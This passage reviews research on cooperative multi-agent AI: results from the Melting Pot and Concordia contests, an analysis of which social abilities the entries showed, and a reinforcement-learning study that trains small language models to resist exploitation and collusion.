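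Melting Pot has grown to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on it, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. On a scale where 1 matches the best earlier baseline, the entries averaged about 1.2. However, the winner was a hand-written program tailored to each substrate.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the successful entries were good at cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it called for, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues predicted an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each label. Each number was the entry's estimated ability if the scenario had that label, or the entry's base rate if it did not. For instance, an entry with a base rate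 of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.5 would have a predicted score of 0.9⁷, or 0.48, in a scenario that called for none of the abilities, and 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or 0.27, in one that called only for reciprocity.

The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some leading teams, including ones that trained their agents, had specialised in situations where cooperation brought little benefit.

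The labels limit what the contest results can show. The labels for choosing partners, shunning others and acting under time pressure applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the results can't show which of the three an entry was good at. Some abilities appeared in only a few scenarios. Tešić and colleagues also profiled only entries whose scores their model predicted reasonably well. Still, the contest gives reason not to treat a high average score as proof that an agent can tell helpers from exploiters.

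### Language models

Language models bring some knowledge of cooperation from their training text, so they might adapt to strangers more easily. The 2024 Concordia Contest tested this in situations where participants' interests partly conflicted. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on new ones. Unlike agents in Melting Pot, which already know the game, these agents had to find out through interaction what counted as cooperation in each new setting before they could decide how far to cooperate. The entries date from 2024, so their performance is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

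Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, used reinforcement learning to make two small models, Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B, harder to exploit. The models played five games, including an eight-round prisoner's dilemma, against three separate pools of scripted opponents. One pool was cooperative, one was adversarial and included a constant defector, and one tried to draw the model into collusion. Each model trained on

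own payoff − λ₁ × exploitability − λ₂ × collusion − λ₃ × harm to others

Exploitability is how much more the adversarial opponents earn than they would in fair play, and the λs are the weights of the penalties. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weights were 2.4 for exploitability, 1.8 for harm to others and 1.0 for collusion. Harm to others in this game means the points the two players miss by not cooperating fully.

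The models first learned from about 32,000 example games played by scripted experts, which made them too cooperative and easier to exploit in every game. Reinforcement learning then corrected this, leaving the models safer than the originals in four of the five games. In a simple form of poker, the best versions of both models gave adversarial opponents no advantage.

Progress was slower in the prisoner's dilemma. A preliminary version of the training left exploitability at about 0.33 after 100 steps, the same as in the untrained model, while an improved version reduced it to 0.312 by step 35. The training method rewards each attempt at a game relative to the average of several attempts, and the preliminary version failed because it subtracted the same penalty from all of them. For example, if two attempts earn 5 and 3, they are 1 above and 1 below average, and subtracting 2 from both leaves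 these differences unchanged, so the model learns nothing from the penalty. Arumugam and colleagues therefore measured exploitability separately for each attempt and compared the attempts round by round.

A model that always defected would have low exploitability without having learned to recognise exploiters. The other terms discourage this strategy because it forgoes cooperation with the friendly pool. To do well on all the terms, a model has to respond to how its opponent plays, and eight rounds give it little time to do so. Its scripted opponents also never learn from it, unlike some of the partners in the experiment by Weis and colleagues.
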